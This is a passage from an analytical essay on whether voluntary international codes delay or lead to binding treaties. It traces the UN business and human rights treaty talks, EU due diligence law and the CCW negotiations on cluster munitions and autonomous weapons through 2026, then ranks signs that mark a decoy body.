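In September 2013 Ecuador called for a binding framework on behalf of more than 85 countries. On 26 June 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to adopt a resolution drafted by Ecuador and South Africa to open negotiations. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa voted in favour. The United States, Japan, South Korea and all nine EU members on the Council voted against, and Brazil, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

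Opponents based much of their case on the Guiding Principles. The American delegation called the Principles a success and said that treaty talks would compete with them, because governments and companies would put less time and money into them once they expected something new. Japan and Ireland also said that the resolution could undermine the Principles, while Britain preferred to concentrate on them and on national law. *Employers Reaffirm Commitment to UN Principles on Business and Human Rights*, from the American business association USCIB, shows that industry representatives made the same argument.

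Other objections had nothing to do with the Principles. The United States doubted that one instrument could deal with so many different problems, or that it could apply to companies, which are not subject to international law. The EU said that no international mechanism could replace strong domestic law. It also objected to the focus on multinationals when local companies committed many of the abuses. A footnote in the resolution excluded purely local businesses from the treaty. Ruggie gave the example of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh whose collapse in 2013 killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The proposed treaty would have covered the foreign brands that bought the clothes, but not the local factory owners.

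The United States and the EU cited the voluntary Guiding Principles against the proposed binding treaty, but they did not quite claim that nothing more was needed, since both conceded that victims still lacked adequate remedies. The EU later came closer to that claim. In a 2017 statement published by the EEAS, its diplomatic service, it said there was no "legal vacuum" and quoted the first Guiding Principle to illustrate the obligations that states already had. In a July 2018 statement included in a UN Human Rights Council document, the EU called the Principles "the authoritative framework".

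The day after the vote, the Council adopted a second resolution by consensus. It renewed the expert group on the Guiding Principles and asked for consultations on legal and practical ways to improve remedies. Its sponsors were Argentina, Ghana, Norway and Russia. Russia had just voted for the treaty talks, so the resolution can't have been purely a tactic of the treaty's opponents. But opponents could support it as an alternative to negotiating, and the Treaty Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that the opponents' offers of compromise had never included a concrete path to a binding text.

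### Treaty talks since 2015

Talks began in 2015, and the chair has issued five drafts, the first in 2018 and the latest in 2023, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*. The United States did not attend until October 2021. CIDSE (2021), a network of Catholic development agencies, reported that the American delegates then opposed a binding instrument and asked the other states to "take a step back".

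Participation has held up better than one might expect. Sudhoff (2025), in *Surprising advances*, counted 74 states at the December 2024 session, and more than 70 attended in October 2025. ESCR-Net, a network that campaigns for the treaty, reports in *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) that the chair then said he intended to finish within two years. States still disagreed over liability, jurisdiction and whether to cover all companies or only multinationals, the question raised by the 2014 footnote.

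Business representatives at that session were still promoting voluntary approaches based on the Guiding Principles. After consultations in April 2026, USCIB repeated that a treaty would fragment the existing framework. ESCR-Net reported from the May consultations that the chair had announced plans for a revised draft in 2027. Friends of the Earth International published *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* on 14 October 2026, during the twelfth session in Geneva.

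### Would a treaty have failed anyway?

Ruggie thought the 2014 initiative would fail unless its sponsors changed course. Fewer than half of the Council's members had voted for it, and the home countries of most multinationals had voted against it. He expected that the talks would either drag on for a decade or more, like those on the 1970s code, or end with developing countries adopting a treaty that the home countries never ratified, so that most multinationals were not bound by it.

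He also thought the subject was too large for one treaty. "Business and human rights" covers labour law, investment law, company law and more, so a text covering all of it would be too abstract to help anyone. In his IHRB article he recommended narrower treaties aimed at specific gaps, which he called "precision tools", and did not oppose binding law as such. The anti-bribery convention is a fair example of what such a treaty can achieve, although he does not use it in the article.

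Ruggie's sharpest criticism was that most of the governments voting for a treaty had done little or nothing to apply the UN Guiding Principles at home. The resolution mentioned the Principles only once, according to IHRB's *UN Human Rights Council Resolutions on a Business Human Rights Treaty* (2014). Ruggie feared that this would feed suspicions that the sponsors had other political aims.

Treaty advocates replied that the two texts were complementary and that the Principles were failing because they were voluntary. The Treaty Alliance said that governments had been slow to apply them and that many victims still had no access to justice. India told the Council that the Principles did little for people whose rights companies had already violated. Advocates also pointed to investment treaties, under which companies could sue governments without owing comparable duties, as Ecuador had experienced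 in the Chevron case.

Not all human rights groups sided with the treaty's sponsors. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to UN Human Rights Council re Business and Human Rights* (2014) supported new legal standards but said it was too early to negotiate, because the scope and likely support were unclear. It asked for an expert group to study gaps in protection first. In 2011, campaign groups had asked the Council for a similar power to study such gaps. Had the Council granted it, the treaty's sponsors might have had a better-prepared proposal by 2014.

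Ruggie's forecast has held up fairly well, since the talks have lasted more than a decade without a treaty. But it was partly circular, because he expected failure mainly on account of the home countries' opposition, and those countries were using his Principles to justify it. He also had an obvious interest in protecting his own work.

Opposition to binding rules was older than the Principles, however. Western governments had resisted such rules in the 1970s, and the Commission had set the Norms aside before Ruggie was appointed. The Principles gave opponents a more respectable argument, but they would probably have voted against the treaty anyway. As with the forest treaty, there is good evidence that governments used a voluntary text to argue against binding rules, but much weaker evidence that the text prevented those rules.

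### From voluntary standard to national law

The Guiding Principles also led to binding law through national parliaments. A parliament can make a voluntary standard of conduct compulsory for companies within its jurisdiction, including foreign companies that do enough business there. It does not need the consent of other countries, so it can act while a treaty is deadlocked. Legislating is easier because the voluntary text has already settled what companies should do. Companies that already comply may also want a law that imposes the same costs on their competitors.

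France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires the largest French companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm caused by their subsidiaries and suppliers. People who suffer harm can sue a company that neglects this duty. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive making due diligence compulsory for large companies, including foreign companies with large sales in the EU. The directive's preamble refers to two voluntary texts, the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines.

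The trend went beyond Europe's largest economies. In U.S. Mission Geneva's *Joint Statement on Business and Human Rights* (2021), the United States and several other governments credited the Principles with more than 50 national action plans, finished or in preparation, and with laws on due diligence and supply chains. The United States had opposed the treaty, so it had a reason to praise the alternative. Other events, particularly the Rana Plaza disaster, also pushed governments to legislate. But these laws took due diligence from the voluntary texts and would probably have looked different without them.

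Parliaments can also weaken the laws they enact. The European Commission proposed cutting back the directive in February 2025, less than a year after its adoption, and the amending law entered into force on 18 March 2026. Due diligence is now compulsory only for EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and for foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, this reduced the number of companies covered by 70%, to 2,907.

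The EU also removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, as Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains. Governments have until 26 July 2028 to write the remaining due diligence rules into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

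The most important change for victims concerns liability. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) reports that the EU deleted the 2024 directive's common rules on when people could sue a company for damages, along with the requirement to review how well the rules on liability and penalties worked. Each member state now decides for itself whether victims can sue.

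A voluntary code can help governments resist a treaty and still lead to binding law by another route. EU governments used the Guiding Principles as a decoy in Geneva, citing them against the treaty, but later turned part of them into domestic law. The United States also used them against the treaty, but has passed no comparable general law on due diligence.

The resulting laws are not a full substitute for the treaty. They apply to large companies with a strong connection to Europe, and a parliamentary majority can cut them back within a year or two. They have also done more to make companies look for risks than to compensate people already harmed. The EU has just removed the common liability rules, which are what treaty advocates want most.

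## Weapons talks under a consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in five protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its members can write binding law, so the CCW is not an empty institution. But they can do so only by consensus, and a few states have used that requirement to keep some weapons under discussion for years without new rules.

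Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions eventually gave up on the CCW and made a treaty elsewhere. Those that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, are still discussing it in the CCW, where talks began in 2014.

### Where one objection is enough

CCW members need consensus to give an expert group its mandate, to adopt a report within the group, and to decide at a later meeting what to do with the report. They must also agree on the agenda and the rules of procedure, so a state can disrupt a meeting over procedure alone. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The next annual meeting used a shortened format with no general debate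 and lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

A protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026 the ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties and the CCW had 128. A state that dislikes a proposed protocol could therefore let the others adopt it and stay out. Treaty opponents block protocols anyway, presumably because a new one would affect them even if they never joined. Other governments would judge their conduct by it, allies that had joined might refuse to take part in some operations, and arms makers would lose customers.

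### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives. Many fail to explode on landing and kill civilians for years afterward. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, a group of states proposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China were among those that refused, and members agreed only to further expert discussions.

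Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of nearly all such weapons.

The Oslo talks also changed governments' positions in Geneva. In mid-2007 the United States announced that it would support negotiations in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November of that year, CCW members told their experts to negotiate a proposal. Governments that had refused to negotiate while the CCW was the only venue became willing once others were writing a stricter treaty without them.

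By the next review conference, in November 2011, they had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones with a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and gone on using those without one for up to 12 years. The United States led the effort, with support from China, India, Israel and Russia. American delegates argued that the states outside the 2008 convention held most of the world's stocks, and that the protocol would immediately put more than two million American cluster munitions off limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that states had never adopted a humanitarian treaty weaker than one already in force. On the last day Costa Rica rejected the text on behalf of 50 countries, using the same veto that had stopped treaty advocates in 2006.

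If adopted, the protocol would have been a binding treaty and removed some old and unreliable weapons. But it would also have given legal approval to newer ones three years after other states had agreed to ban them. Even a binding treaty can be a decoy. A government under pressure to join the stricter 2008 convention could have replied that it already belonged to a treaty on cluster munitions. It is impossible to know whether governments would have done this, because the protocol was never adopted. Its rejection also left the oldest munitions legal for every state outside the 2008 convention.

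By the end of 2023, members of that convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 1.5 million cluster munitions. The convention may also have had some influence outside its membership, since the last American manufacturer stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 although the United States never joined. But Russia and Ukraine, which also stayed out, have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

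In 1996 CCW members restricted landmines but did not ban them, so Canada and others organised a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines a year later. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from that treaty because of the threat from Russia. Negotiating outside a consensus forum removes the veto, but the new treaty does not bind the states that would have vetoed it, and their conduct can persuade members to withdraw.

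### From expert talks to voluntary principles

In 2013 campaign groups began demanding a ban on autonomous weapons, and CCW members agreed to a French proposal to discuss the subject. The members held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2016 review conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

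In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Most restate existing duties, for example that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Two are particularly useful to treaty opponents. Under principle (h), states should consider how the technology could help armed forces obey the laws of war. An American statement of September 2020, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, cited it to argue that a principal challenge was obtaining the technology's humanitarian and security benefits. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, and any government can quote this against a proposal to negotiate elsewhere.

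Treaty opponents then offered voluntary texts in place of a treaty. The United States suggested a non-binding code of conduct before the 2021 review conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate. In 2022 the United States joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain in proposing "principles and good practices", while Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador and others called for a binding instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of papers.

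The best-known voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States presented in The Hague in February 2023. Its good practices are based on Pentagon policy. When Breaking Defense (2023), a trade publication, asked about a treaty at about the same time, the State Department said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating one because states in the expert group still disagreed about basic matters. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the United States was one of the states disagreeing.

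The United States proposed the declaration while rejecting a treaty, which fits the pattern of a decoy. But it also had substantive reasons: according to Breaking Defense, American officials feared that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it, and would not address the dangers of military algorithms outside weapons. The declaration does cover all military uses of AI, which the Geneva talks do not. More than 50 states later endorsed it.

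The Hague meeting was the first of three summits on military AI, separate from the civilian AI summits. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported its non-binding "call to action". A similar number adopted a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. If Washington or Beijing had valued these summits as a way to prevent a treaty, they would probably have kept signing, since the texts committed them to so little.

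### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so treaty advocates have used it to show how much support they have. Their first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he reported in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). In its contribution, the United States defended the CCW's expert group. It credited the group with a significant body of work, including the eleven principles, and wrote that the group's mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

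In the 2023 committee debate, one government cited the existing forum more plainly. According to the United Nations, its delegation objected that the draft resolution focused one-sidedly on risks, and insisted that work continue in the expert group under its discussion mandate and "the principle of consensus". This kind of argument is a sign of a decoy institution, although the resolution asked only for a report.

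The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 resolution called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. It passed in committee on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus opposed it, and China abstained.

### The draft text, 2023–2026

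In November 2023 CCW members told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch disarmament mission, whose ambassador chaired the group, wrote in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that this was the group's first three-year mandate, and that members wanted the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Reaching Critical Will wrote that the mandate's caveats were designed to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations".

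From 2024 the chair revised a "rolling text" after each session. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that no state had to adopt whatever the group produced. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), carried a standard warning that no part was agreed until all of it was.

Even so, the text attracted support. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted a working paper for a slightly larger group of supporters, which included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so some of the demand came from states with advanced weapons industries. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that more than 70 states had taken this position by the following summer,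 and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them.

When the group's last session opened, the chair reminded delegates that they had to deliver a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more". According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, he later told the committee preparing the review conference that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Turkey called the elements "a solid basis" for future work.

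*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞 that draws on the official documents, gives the fullest description of the agreed elements. They cover lethal systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack has chosen the specific target and timing. Under these elements, states should keep such systems under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to shut a system down where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

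These limits are more specific than the 2019 principles, but the group reached agreement partly by leaving out the most disputed points. In a working paper, the ICRC complained that members had mostly confirmed general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on any real prohibitions. The text omits a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, which had wide support, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

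The exclusion also leaves some of the best-known military uses of AI outside these talks. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in a Swiss weekly, notes that the United States used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. If a person approved each target and the time of the strike, however quickly, the agreed description would not cover the system.

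### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Before the conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, states had proposed very different plans. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Magnus Løvold covers the CCW in a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly sympathises with treaty advocates. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower timetable, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

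In a working paper of 4 November, the United States said it preferred a non-binding instrument because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
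| Schialer | New protocol | Draft by 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda and demanded a change to the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the EU from speaking, so from Tuesday delegates discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings closed to the public. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The broadcaster swissinfo also reported that nearly 100 did.

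*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening, there were square brackets around every operative part of the plan for a protocol by 2028. Somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. The majority conceded more during the night, and the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

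At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a draft that no longer promised a treaty. Under it, they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. American delegates had been just as strict about wording in the 2000 forest talks.

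Under the adopted mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development. The group's report, due at the 2028 annual meeting, must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

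Løvold's account of the last night is hard to verify, because the meetings were closed and the final document doesn't name the objectors. It also leaves the American role unclear. He describes the United States and Russia weakening the text together during the week, and swissinfo named the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, but he reports only Russian objections from the last hours. The Americans might have accepted the two o'clock draft, which left its legal force open. In the mercury talks, several governments had been content to let the United States object for them. Russia's refusal was enough under the consensus rule, so it is unknown how many other states would have refused.

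The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an "empty agreement". The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry had some reason to be pleased, because a Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference. Tegmark's description is wrong by the test used for the forest forum, because the group can write policy.

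### Delay by design, or slow progress?

Treaty advocates who suspect deliberate delay see evidence of it in the wording of successive mandates. In 2013 members agreed to discuss the subject, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Each new mandate came closer to a treaty, but none used the word "negotiate", which Russia still would not accept after more than ten years of talks. The American proposal would have delayed a report until 2031, when the technology will be much harder to restrict.

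The CCW, however, has members that an outside treaty would probably lack. Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss negotiator, told WOZ that it was one of the last processes on the laws of war in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together, and that this cooperation was valuable in itself. Japan argued similarly in 2024, asking for effective rules rather than binding ones and stressing that states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 adds that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrain Japan but not its neighbours.

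CCW protocols are optional too, which weakens this argument. Russia's participation in the talks helps only if Russia eventually joins the resulting protocol, or at least lets others adopt it. A weak text that all the military powers follow could still do more good than a strict one they ignore, but there is no evidence so far that they would follow even a weak one.

The draft has matured since 2023, when there was no common text. In 2026 every member accepted a description of the weapons and a list of precautions. The new mandate is a year shorter than the last one and requires the group to address the question of legal force, which earlier mandates let it avoid. But one state can still prevent the group from recommending a protocol.

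Russia's conduct looks more like deliberate delay than slow progress, because a government that wanted a workable text would be unlikely to spend several meetings on who may speak. The evidence on the United States is more mixed. The United States has helped write the elements, and its reasons for preferring voluntary rules could be sincere, but its timetable would also have suited a government that wanted to wait. There is little sign that anyone set up the talks as a decoy. France proposed them when no treaty was under negotiation, and many treaty advocates have wanted to keep them in the CCW.

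Those advocates could also leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Norway needed only 46 governments to start talks on cluster munitions, and 163 have now voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. They could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority in 2013, within a week of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking it at a conference that worked by consensus. The CCW can delay a treaty on autonomous weapons only as long as the treaty's supporters choose to wait. So far they have preferred a chance of binding the main military powers to a certain treaty without them, but Løvold thinks they should stop waiting after November.

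The expert group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again that August and September. If delay is the purpose, treaty opponents will probably reopen elements they accepted in 2026 and use up some of the group's ten days a year on procedure. In its 2028 report, the group would then make no recommendation on legal form or would ask for more time. The clearest evidence of deliberate delay would be a government citing the group's unfinished work as a reason to vote against negotiations in the General Assembly or to stay away from talks elsewhere.

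If the talks are a first step toward a binding treaty, members should have a complete draft to discuss by their annual meeting in November 2027, and it should contain at least one prohibition that the laws of war do not already imply. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would be a good test, since it had wide support but failed. Russia and the United States would have to let the other members adopt a protocol in 2028, but would not have to promise to join it.

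## Which signs distinguish a decoy from a first step

Binding treaties followed three of the six bodies and texts compared below. Treaty opponents had promoted the idea behind one of those three, and the other two had no deadline for deciding on a treaty. Some of the signs that seem most suspicious when a body is founded are therefore poor guides to whether a treaty will follow.

| Body or text | Who proposed it | What it allows | Date for deciding on a treaty | Later use | Outcome |
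|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Forum on Forests, 2000 | United States, a treaty opponent | Voluntary policy, with no power to oblige or pay | 2005 | Some opponents asked to strengthen existing arrangements instead of adopting a treaty | No treaty |
| Commission on Sustainable Development, 1992 | Campaign groups and governments that had wanted a stronger body | Reviews and recommendations | None | The Commission itself called for binding rules on trade in chemicals | Chemicals convention in 1998 |
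| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Leaders of some 25 countries with opposing aims | Self-chosen emission targets and promises of finance | None | Governments copied its provisions into later agreements | Paris Agreement in 2015 |
| Mercury partnerships, 2005 | United States, Australia, Japan and Canada | Voluntary projects | 2007, then 2009 | China and India cited voluntary work against a treaty | Minamata Convention in 2013 |
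| UN Guiding Principles on business, 2011 | The UN's special representative | Voluntary standards | None | The United States and the EU cited them against treaty talks | National and EU laws, treaty talks unfinished |
| Autonomous weapons talks in the CCW, 2014 | France | Any rules, but only by consensus | 2028 | One government cited them against a UN resolution | Agreed elements, no treaty |

A body can be both a decoy and a first step, as the Guiding Principles were a decoy in Geneva and a first step in Paris and Brussels. It is therefore useful to ask which description better fits what governments do with a body over a stated period.

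A sign helps distinguish a decoy from a first step if it is more common among decoys than among other bodies. Statisticians call the ratio of the two frequencies a likelihood ratio. If opponents proposed 60% of decoys and 30% of other bodies, for example, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless, however suspicious it looks. Six cases are far too few to measure these ratios, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the cases and some larger studies.

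### Signs of a decoy

From the most to the least informative, the signs are:

1. Governments cite the body to turn down a binding proposal.
2. Treaty opponents strike powers, or words such as "negotiate", out of its mandate.
3. Treaty opponents proposed or designed it.
4. No review date forces a decision on a treaty.
5. It produces much the same output every year.
6. Its mandate bars it from making rules.

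Citation comes first because a body becomes a decoy when it is cited as a reason not to negotiate a treaty. The other signs are only clues to that use. A citation matters more when more of the argument rests on it. In 2014 the United States argued that treaty talks would compete with the Guiding Principles, which made the voluntary text a reason for voting no. A delegate's passing praise for an existing forum is a much weaker sign. Citation is also a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow. China and India cited voluntary work on mercury as an argument against a treaty in October 2008, then accepted treaty talks four months later.

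Deletions come next because they show that somebody refused a stronger version. But Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree, they may bargain over soft law almost as hard as over a treaty, because soft law in one forum can affect binding rules in another. A government may therefore delete a word because it fears how others would use it, without planning to use the weakened text as an excuse. Under a consensus rule, a deletion may also show only what one state wanted.

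Who proposed a voluntary body is weaker evidence of whether it is a decoy than it first appears. Treaty opponents proposed the forest forum and provided most of the support for mercury partnerships, but only mercury got a treaty. Any compromise on a voluntary body will probably resemble something the opponents suggested, because they have to be persuaded to accept it.

A missing review date is a poor way to tell decoys from first steps in the six cases. The forest forum had a date and produced no treaty, while the Copenhagen Accord had none and a treaty followed. The terms of the review seem to matter more. A review is modest evidence of a first step if governments must choose between prepared options, as under the 2007 mercury decision, but not if they only have to consider the question, as under the forest compromise.

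### Why inactivity proves little

Many organisations stagnate without anyone having intended it, so a body that issues similar declarations every year was not necessarily designed to achieve nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined the records of 70 international economic organisations from 1948 to 2013. All had a secretariat or headquarters and aimed for free trade among their members.

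Gray treated an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she used a standard economic model to predict how much the members would trade with one another, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and shared borders, languages and colonial history. Active organisations whose members traded less than predicted were "zombies". About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead.

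These figures limit how strongly inactivity can indicate a decoy. If 38% of ordinary organisations are zombies, the likelihood ratio for stagnation cannot exceed about 2.6, even if every decoy stagnates. The real ratio is probably lower, because some decoys are active. It is also uncertain whether the 38% applies to other fields. Trade between members depends on much besides the organisation, and an environmental forum has no equivalent of a trade model for measuring its results.

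Gray attributes much of the variation to whether a secretariat can attract good staff and act on its own authority. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown to acknowledge the Guyanese prime minister's role in founding it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous by regional standards, and nobody chose its capital to make CARICOM fail. But the country later became one of the poorest in the hemisphere, violent crime rose in Georgetown, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts.

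She also argues against the idea that states design organisations to fail. She reasons that no state has to create an international organisation, so governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one they expected to achieve nothing. Terry Moe, who studied American public agencies, argued that competing factions could compromise on a design that did not work, but she thinks this fits domestic agencies better than international ones.

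Gray's argument is convincing for trade organisations, whose members gain little from a body that does not increase trade. It is less convincing when states are discussing a treaty, because a decoy that forestalls the treaty benefits its sponsors even if it produces nothing else, and a small secretariat costs much less than binding limits on logging or emissions. Her findings are a good reason to assume at first that any given stagnant body is unlikely to be a decoy, but they do not rule out the possibility.

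In a later policy brief for the United Nations University's policy research centre, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record instead of relying on its general reputation. This is a sensible way to judge repeated output such as a yearly declaration, which is a worse sign if the same body used to do more. New names should count for little. Gray's 2018 article describes how attempts at economic cooperation in Central Asia went through five versions in about twenty years, and the UN has likewise had a succession of forest bodies.

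### Why non-binding form proves little

The lack of a binding founding treaty is at most a weak sign of a decoy, because many working institutions also lack one. Bodies founded on non-binding instruments make up a third of all operating international organisations, according to *The New Terrain of Global Governance*. *Cooperation under autonomy* presents a dataset of bodies that hold regular high-level meetings but have no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. These include the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative, which governments use for work they take seriously.

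Governments often have domestic reasons for avoiding a treaty. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) analyses formal and informal bodies created between 1950 and 2005, and links the choice between them to the power of the states involved and the domestic opponents of their foreign policies. A government that expects to lose a ratification vote may prefer an informal body even if it wants strong action.

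The United States is the most important example, because it has proposed so many of the voluntary alternatives. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes this process as "dying a slow death for decades". Many of the most consequential recent American agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding. An American proposal for a voluntary body may therefore reflect the difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate, and the State Department might have made it even under a president who favoured binding rules.

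Treaty advocates can have similar reasons for accepting a softer text. In a study of 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, Spilker found that countries were less likely to ratify when their constitution required a legislative supermajority, or when the treaty had precise obligations, strong monitoring and formal dispute settlement. An advocate who wants many members may have to accept vaguer obligations, weaker monitoring or less formal dispute settlement.

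Roger warns that if domestic politics and power explain the growth of informal bodies, many may be badly suited to the problems they are supposed to address. A body can be too weak for its task because of how the parliaments of its founding states work, even if no one meant to forestall a treaty.

### Signs of a first step

The strongest sign that a body is a first step is that its voluntary rules become binding law, since that is what makes it a first step. Being cited as a reason not to negotiate a treaty is the strongest sign of a decoy for the same reason. Binding law usually comes too late to help anyone judging a new body, and it counts only if it came from the voluntary rules. EU law took due diligence from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whereas the decision to negotiate a mercury treaty followed an American election and owed little to the Global Mercury Partnership.

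New authority over the disputed question is the best early sign that an institution is a first step, because governments give something up when they grant it. The successor to the Commission on Sustainable Development gained rank but hardly any authority. A growing budget is a less reliable sign, because one body's funding can rise or fall with the finances of the whole UN.

Another encouraging sign is a new text that rules out something governments were free to do under the old one. Greater precision, which the texts on autonomous weapons gained between 2019 and 2026, is a weaker sign because delegates can be precise about points on which they already agree.

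Required reporting ranks last among these signs, though it is a real obligation that governments have often resisted. Voluntary reporting is still weaker evidence, even when nearly every government takes part, because a government can stop whenever the questions become awkward.

It would help to know how often voluntary texts are followed by treaties, but nobody appears to have counted. Starting from existing treaties and looking for earlier declarations would give far too high a figure, because most subjects important enough for a treaty have produced some declaration first. A proper count would list the declarations and codes from some past decade, including the forgotten ones, and check which were followed by treaties. Even that count wouldn't show whether the voluntary texts helped bring the treaties about.

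### An illustrative calculation

Likelihood ratios provide a simple way to combine signs. One starts with the odds that a body is a decoy before looking at any of its particular features, then multiplies by the ratio for each sign:

new odds = initial odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …

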